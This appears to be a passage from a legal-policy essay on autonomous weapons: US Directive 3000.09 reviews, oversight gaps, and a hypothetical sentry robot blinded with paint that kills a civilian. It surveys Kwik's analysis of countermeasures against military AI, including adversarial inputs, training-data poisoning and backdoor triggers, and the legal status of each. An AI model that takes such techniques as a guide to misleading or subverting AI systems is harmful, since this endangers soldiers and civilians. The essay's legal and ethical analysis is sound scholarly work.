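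A skeet that cannot complete its engagement has no way to signal an operator for further input, so it must destroy itself to comply with the directive. A dud has neither completed its engagement nor destroyed itself, but the directive no longer covers it because unexploded ordnance is excluded.

Many sensor-fuzed weapons may never need the senior review. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which it defines to include some homing munitions that find their target after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the munition's sensor will encounter only targets an operator has selected. As under the GGE's description, the outcome depends on the order the crew is given. A bomb sent against a particular tank formation could qualify for the exemption, but the same bomb sent against any armoured vehicle in the area probably would not.

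Under the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, a device that automatically dazzles drone cameras could avoid the senior review, but it would still need a legal review and testing. Officials also have to document why it is exempt. For weapons that are not exempt, the deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

### Who sees the results

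A Department of Defense article on the 2023 revision defends the directive as "something more" than the extensive testing and oversight that every weapon already receives. Breaking Defense reported that advocates and experts thought the new text gave officials clearer guidance but imposed no major new limits. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, wrote that the revision seemed designed to make it easier to bring autonomous weapons into service. These readings are compatible because a clearer procedure makes it easier to get a weapon approved.

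The public cannot check how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 congressional report which found that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review since it was introduced in 2012. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, an official declined to discuss individual systems. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) called this silence a seemingly de facto standard. The Defense Department has a fair reason to keep test results secret, since a list of countermeasures that work would help an enemy. That reason is much weaker for the number of weapons reviewed, approved and rejected.

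In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Some projects were at an early stage, and the auditors checked them against a memo, not Directive 3000.09. But the directive also relies on monitoring to catch failures that trials missed. The Pentagon's responsible AI office had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February.

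### The revision ordered in 2026

On 5 June 2026 the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year after that. The directive had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December.

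Yearly revision could help the rules keep up with new countermeasures. But the memorandum is also meant to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted in Gallego, 2026). Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that cutting back tests and reviews would increase the risk of friendly fire and civilian deaths.

He also said an enemy might cause such an incident on purpose. American forces depend on bases in allied countries, and an ally might close them after an American weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could then gain more by deceiving a weapon into attacking the wrong people than by making it miss. Testing whether a weapon hits its intended target would not reveal this weakness unless testers also tried to redirect it towards people it should spare.

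## Who answers when a blinded weapon hits the wrong target

Suppose an army guards a depot in an occupied town with an armed robot. The robot has just detected a man with a rifle when someone runs up behind it and sprays paint over its cameras. The robot still fires at the man's last position, which its software has stored, but the man has gone, and the bullets kill a baker on his way to work.

Responsibility for the baker's death may depend on whether the person with the spray can is an enemy soldier or a civilian, whether she expected the robot to stop or knew that it would shoot, and whether the army bought a robot that stops when blinded or one that carries on. Someone who immobilises a robotaxi risks a vandalism charge or a civil claim, but in a war the law may treat the person with the can as the attacker.

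### Whose attack it was

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". An attacker must verify the target and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must also hold back if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Someone who merely hinders an enemy weapon must take constant care to spare civilians, but does not have to weigh harm against advantage. If nobody knows which side is the attacker, each side can leave an attacker's duties to the other.

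Code, like paint, is not violent in itself, so many lawyers judge a cyber operation by its effects. They count it as an attack if whoever carried it out could reasonably foresee that it would kill, injure or cause damage. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (Kwik, 2024, International Review of the Red Cross) applies this reasoning to countermeasures against AI.

Kwik concentrates on countermeasures that exploit a system's dependence on training data. An adversarial input is a misleading pattern like the one on the umbrella that drew in drones. In 2017, for example, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology printed a plastic turtle that Google's image classifier labelled a rifle with about 90 per cent certainty. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the system learns something false. A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted through poisoned data. The system works normally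 until the enemy displays it.

The legal status of a countermeasure depends mainly on what its author wants and can foresee. Kwik distinguishes five strategies:

- A military false positive makes the weapon attack its owner's forces.
- A civilian false positive makes it attack civilians.
- An agnostic false positive makes it waste shots, and the author does not care on what.
- A false negative makes it overlook the author's own soldiers or equipment.
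- A random drop makes it less accurate, whatever mistakes result.

A countermeasure meant to turn the weapon on soldiers or civilians is itself an attack, because its purpose is violence. The Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), also by Kwik, describes a hypothetical army that has turtle figurines handed out at a market in an occupied town. The occupier's sentry guns classify the turtles as rifles and shoot the villagers carrying them. The army behind the figurines has attacked civilians, even though the guns belong to its enemy. Causing a false negative is usually not an attack, because it makes the weapon less violent. Causing agnostic false positives or random drops is an attack only if the party using the countermeasure could reasonably foresee the harm.

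Painting over a weapon's lens is most like causing a bomb to drop at random. Kwik's example is smoke that blinds a guided bomb, which may then hit its target, an empty field or a neighbourhood. He also writes that blinding a drone's camera with a laser is not in itself an attack. But the foreseeability test comes from the general definition of an attack, so painting over a lens should also count as an attack when a shooting is the foreseeable result.

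### What the soldier could foresee

If the person with the can is an enemy soldier, responsibility under Kwik's test depends on what she knew about the robot.

| What the soldier knew | Is the shooting her attack? | What the robot's owner answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Robots of this type stop when blinded, but this one has a fault | No | The fault, and any failure to switch the robot off |
| They have fired blind before, and the street is busy | Yes | Using a robot known to fire blind |
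| They fire blind, and she wants this one to hit passers-by | Yes, and possibly a war crime | Using such a robot, and any failure to switch it off |
| Nothing about how they react | Probably not | The choice of fallback behaviour |

Foreseeability also depends on timing. Poisoned data may sit in a weapon for months before anyone uses the weapon, so the person who poisoned it can rarely foresee a particular death, while the soldier with the can is in the street and can see who is nearby.

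Lawyers disagree most about the soldier who disables a robot's sensors knowing that it may fire blind, but not wanting it to. The *Oslo Manual*, a restatement of existing law by a group of experts, covers people who hack enemy weapons. As Kwik summarises it, a hacker who takes control of a weapon assumes responsibility for its use, to the extent of that control and for as long as it lasts. A hacker who intends the weapon to strike indiscriminately also becomes the attacker. If the hacker merely foresees such strikes, the owner keeps the attacker's duties, though the hacker may still have failed to take constant care. When both sides are struggling for control, it may be impossible to hold either responsible. CCDCOE's *Scenario 27*, a legal exercise from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes a case in which two states struggle for control of a missile.

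William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, also emphasises what the defender wants. He calls diverting a weapon without choosing a new target for it a "parry". In the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026), he writes that there is a strong case for treating a state as the attacker if it takes complete control of an enemy missile and uses it. If the state only deflects the missile, the side that fired it is probably still responsible for the violence. He expects the many cases in between to be difficult. Spraying the robot is closer to a parry than to a takeover, because the soldier did not choose the baker as a target or the direction of fire.

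Kwik would go further than the manual and place the attacker's duties on anyone who foresees that the weapon will strike indiscriminately. He argues that even a careful owner often cannot detect a trick against AI before it works, since people may be unable to see the pattern. That reasoning doesn't apply to paint, because software can recognise a black image almost at once and the owner decided in advance what the robot would do next.

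Kwik's test could also reward a bad design. If an army lets everyone know that its robots shoot when blinded, every soldier who sprays one can foresee a shooting, so the army has made its opponents responsible for its own choice of fallback. Kwik limits this danger by keeping the owner responsible for countermeasures it could foresee and identify, such as paint. For paint, the fairest reading is therefore that the soldier's duties are added to the owner's without reducing them.

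### Does this burden people who defend themselves?

The law already expects a soldier who shoots back to estimate civilian casualties, since the definition of an attack includes violence in defence. A soldier under fire from a machine might fairly object to having to do the same before disabling it, but the law requires only feasible precautions, and someone with three seconds to act can do very little.

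This weighing would also seldom rule out blinding the robot. Suppose the robot has pinned down eight soldiers, who estimate a one in 50 chance that it will kill a passer-by if they blind it. The expected harm is 0.02 deaths, which is hardly excessive compared with the escape of eight soldiers. If a market is in progress and they expect the blinded robot to kill ten people, they should look for another way, such as waiting until the crowd leaves or spraying the robot when its gun points at a wall.

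The objection is stronger when it concerns what the soldier can know. Armies have good reason to keep fallback behaviour secret, because an enemy who knows that a robot stops when blinded will use paint to stop it. A soldier who sprays the robot therefore has to guess how it will respond. Under a fair version of the test, the first person to spray a new type of robot would be held to a very low standard, and those who have heard what happened would be held to a higher one.

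Defenders sometimes put their own people at risk. In the Second World War the British fed Germany false intelligence that led it to bomb civilian neighbourhoods by mistake. Kwik classes this as an agnostic false positive, since the aim was presumably to keep the bombs away from their intended targets. Calling it an attack "against the adversary" is awkward when the victims are the defender's own citizens. *The redirection of attacks by defending forces* (2021) distinguishes sending a missile back towards the enemy, which it considers an attack, from redirecting one onto people under the defender's own control, which also raises questions of human rights law. The baker probably belongs to the soldier's own side, because the enemy occupies the town.

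### Ruse and perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol allows ruses of war, which mislead an enemy without breaking any other rule of IHL. If the soldier creeps up to the robot behind a sheet painted to look like the depot wall, she is using a ruse, as with any other camouflage.

The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone, while intending to betray that belief. Suppose the soldier waves a white flag, and the robot's operator orders it to hold fire and comes out to take her prisoner. If she then shoots him, this is perfidy because he trusted a signal that the law obliged him to respect.

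A soldier who approaches in civilian clothes and only paints the cameras is a harder case. She abuses civilians' protection, but she has not killed, injured or captured an enemy. Kwik calls this "simple perfidy" and considers it undesirable because it weakens protections that real civilians depend on.

It is also unclear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine. Suppose soldiers wear sunglasses that make a robot with no operator classify them as Red Cross staff, and they exploit the mistake to kill the troops behind it. Kwik thinks Article 37 refers to a human enemy, since a machine only executes its program and cannot trust anyone. One could reply that the robot applies its owner's decision to spare protected people, so tricking the robot betrays the owner. The reply seems to fit the rule's purpose better, because if soldiers could lawfully fake surrender to robots, armies would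 have a reason to program robots to ignore surrender, and soldiers who really had given up would die.

Intent would be difficult to prove in either case. The soldiers may know that the sunglasses work without knowing whether the robot labels the wearer "Red Cross", "civilian" or "tree". Kwik suggests that it should matter whether the soldiers deliberately tried to produce a protected label.

### The civilian with the spray can

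Suppose the person with the can is a civilian. Enemy soldiers may attack her only if painting the robot counts as direct participation, so her act has to meet all three criteria in the ICRC's 2009 guidance, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*.

The first criterion is the threshold of harm. The ICRC counts sabotage and denying an enemy the use of equipment as military harm, even when the effect is small. Blinding a sentry robot therefore meets the threshold, even if nobody dies and someone wipes the lenses clean a minute later.

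The second criterion is direct causation, which the ICRC interprets to mean that the act must cause the harm in one causal step. Spraying paint on the lens blinds the robot in one step, but making or selling the paint does not, even though the sprayer needed it. A lookout who warns the sprayer of approaching patrols would also participate directly if the two were carrying out a coordinated operation, because the ICRC assesses such an operation as a whole.

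The link to the conflict, which the ICRC calls belligerent nexus, is the hardest to establish, because it depends on what the act is designed to do. The same ten seconds with a spray can could have several explanations:

- She blinds the robot so that insurgents can escape. This is direct participation. The ICRC reaches the same conclusion about civilians who block a road to delay government troops during an insurgent withdrawal.
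- She is protesting against the occupation. The ICRC excludes civil unrest whose main purpose is to express dissatisfaction, so she probably keeps her protection, although the robot is just as blind.
- The robot is firing unlawfully at her neighbours. Necessary and proportionate force to defend them is not direct participation. The ICRC points out that otherwise an unlawful attack would become lawful as soon as its victims resisted.
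- Someone has told her that the can contains lens cleaner. She is unaware of her part in the operation, so she remains protected.

The ICRC infers an act's purpose from its design and from facts that others can verify, and normally disregards private motives. A child or someone acting under threats can therefore lose protection. A guard who looks up and sees an arm holding a can has almost no time to find such facts, and when in doubt must presume that the person holding it is protected. The robot would need a proxy for that person's purpose, and after the first second it has no picture.

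If she is participating in hostilities, enemy soldiers may lawfully attack her during the act, but not a week later while she is shopping. They could still arrest her then. Unlike a soldier, a civilian has no legal right to fight, so a court could try her for the sabotage and perhaps for the baker's death. Losing protection from attack is separate from criminal punishment, so the spraying could be illegal even if she kept that protection.

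Critics think the ICRC's criteria protect too many people from attack. Krebsbach (2017), in *Totality of the Circumstances*, argues that they give humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. The dispute matters little for a woman who paints a robot to help insurgents, because she loses her protection even under the ICRC's criteria. But a broader test might also allow an attack on the shopkeeper who knowingly sold her the paint. The ICRC's narrower test seems safer here, because soldiers cannot tell from a distance which shopkeepers knew what their customers were planning.

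### The commander, the developer and the state

The commander's responsibility depends on what he knew about the fallback. If he knew the robot would shoot at a remembered position when blinded, and he deployed the robot on a street that people use, he accepted that it might fire without current information about who was there. The attack could be indiscriminate, and he could face prosecution if he knowingly accepted excessive civilian deaths. If the manual told him the robot stops when blinded, he probably lacked the knowledge that a war crime requires.

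*Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) calls this difficulty an accountability gap in criminal law, because people with little or no control over a weapon's targeting may lack the intent or knowledge that a crime requires. The article replies to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who compares such weapons' mistakes with people's. A human guard who honestly and reasonably mistook the baker for a gunman would not be a war criminal either.

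Heller's comparison is fair about the verdict, but the investigations would differ. Investigators can ask a human guard what he noticed and why he fired. With the robot, they have to split those questions among the commander, the programmers and the officials who approved it, each of whom may have acted reasonably on what the others said.

The developer knows best what the robot does when blinded. If the company disclosed that the robot fires in that state, the army decided to use it anyway, but much of the blame shifts back to the company if it hid a failed test. A robot designed to stop that keeps shooting because of a software fault looks like an ordinary defective product. If it keeps shooting by design, it is not defective in that sense, and the company can say it delivered what the army ordered. U.S. policy under Directive 3000.09 would still count against a robot that keeps firing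 instead of ending the engagement.

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. This would help the baker's family if the army had broken the law by using a weapon whose effects it could not limit. If everyone took feasible precautions and the failure was unforeseeable, there may be no violation, and the family may have no right to compensation under the law of war.

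### Sparrow's argument that nobody can fairly be responsible

Robert Sparrow, whose later work on surrender appears above, argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons leave nobody who can fairly answer for what they do. His imagined weapon deliberately kills people whom a soldier would be a war criminal for killing, and does so for reasons of its own. Sparrow (2007) starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then considers the candidates in turn:

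1. The designers built the machine to make its own choices, so holding them responsible for a particular choice is unfair, especially if they warned the army that it might choose badly.
2. The commander ordered the machine into battle but did not control which target it would choose.
3. The machine made the choice, but it cannot suffer, so nobody can meaningfully punish it.

Since nobody is left, he concludes that it would be unethical to send such weapons to war.

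The painted robot is a poor example of Sparrow's problem because it did not choose anything. It followed a rule, "fire at the last stored position", that one person wrote and another approved. Sparrow's argument has more force against software that learned its behaviour. But even if the robot had learned to fire into darkness from its training data, the developers could have found the problem by testing it with the lens covered. The argument works best for behaviour that no reasonable test would have revealed, which excludes most failures caused by paint.

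Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but suggest that a person of high standing could volunteer to accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. They call this a "blank check". A general who had signed one would have a strong reason to ask how the robot behaves when its cameras are covered in paint. But consent does not fully meet Sparrow's demand for justice. If an innocent man volunteers to serve a murderer's sentence, the court has still punished the wrong person. The proposal is more convincing as a way to decide who must resign, pay or explain than who is guilty.

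*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that it is incoherent to say a machine truly decides but cannot be responsible for its decisions. If the robot is a real agent, it can bear responsibility itself. If not, its "decisions" are those of the people and institutions that built and sent it. This argument fits the painted robot well. However, an institution can divide a decision among so many people that none of them did anything seriously wrong, so showing that people made the decision does not show which of them to blame.

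Others doubt that punishing a machine is necessarily impossible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls Sparrow's worry the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. Some future machine might be punishable, but punishing the robot at the depot would amount to correcting its software, which the army should do anyway.

### The GGE's position

Under the December 2025 draft from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, states, parties to a conflict and individuals remain responsible for their decisions about these weapons at all times, because "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States must ensure that individuals are accountable, including by keeping each weapon within a responsible chain of human command. This applies throughout a weapon's life, so it covers the people who chose the weapon's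 fallback behaviour as well as the commander who used it.

This would prevent an army from telling the baker's family that the robot was responsible. But Sparrow never proposed blaming the robot, and the draft does not answer his argument that blaming any of the people would also be unfair. It does not explain how to divide responsibility between a commander and a developer, or specifically address an opponent who interferes with the weapon. The person with the can would presumably be held responsible under the ordinary law of war, though it remains uncertain who the attacker is.

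Much would then depend on how long the cameras had been black before the first shot. If the robot's log shows 40 seconds, the operator had time to switch the robot off, but if it shows half a second, only a different design could have saved the baker. Kwik urges owners to keep good records, since they are probably the only ones who can work out what went wrong. The draft requires states to have effective "internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, so the army that owns the robot would examine its own log, and it would have an obvious interest in blaming the paint on the cameras.
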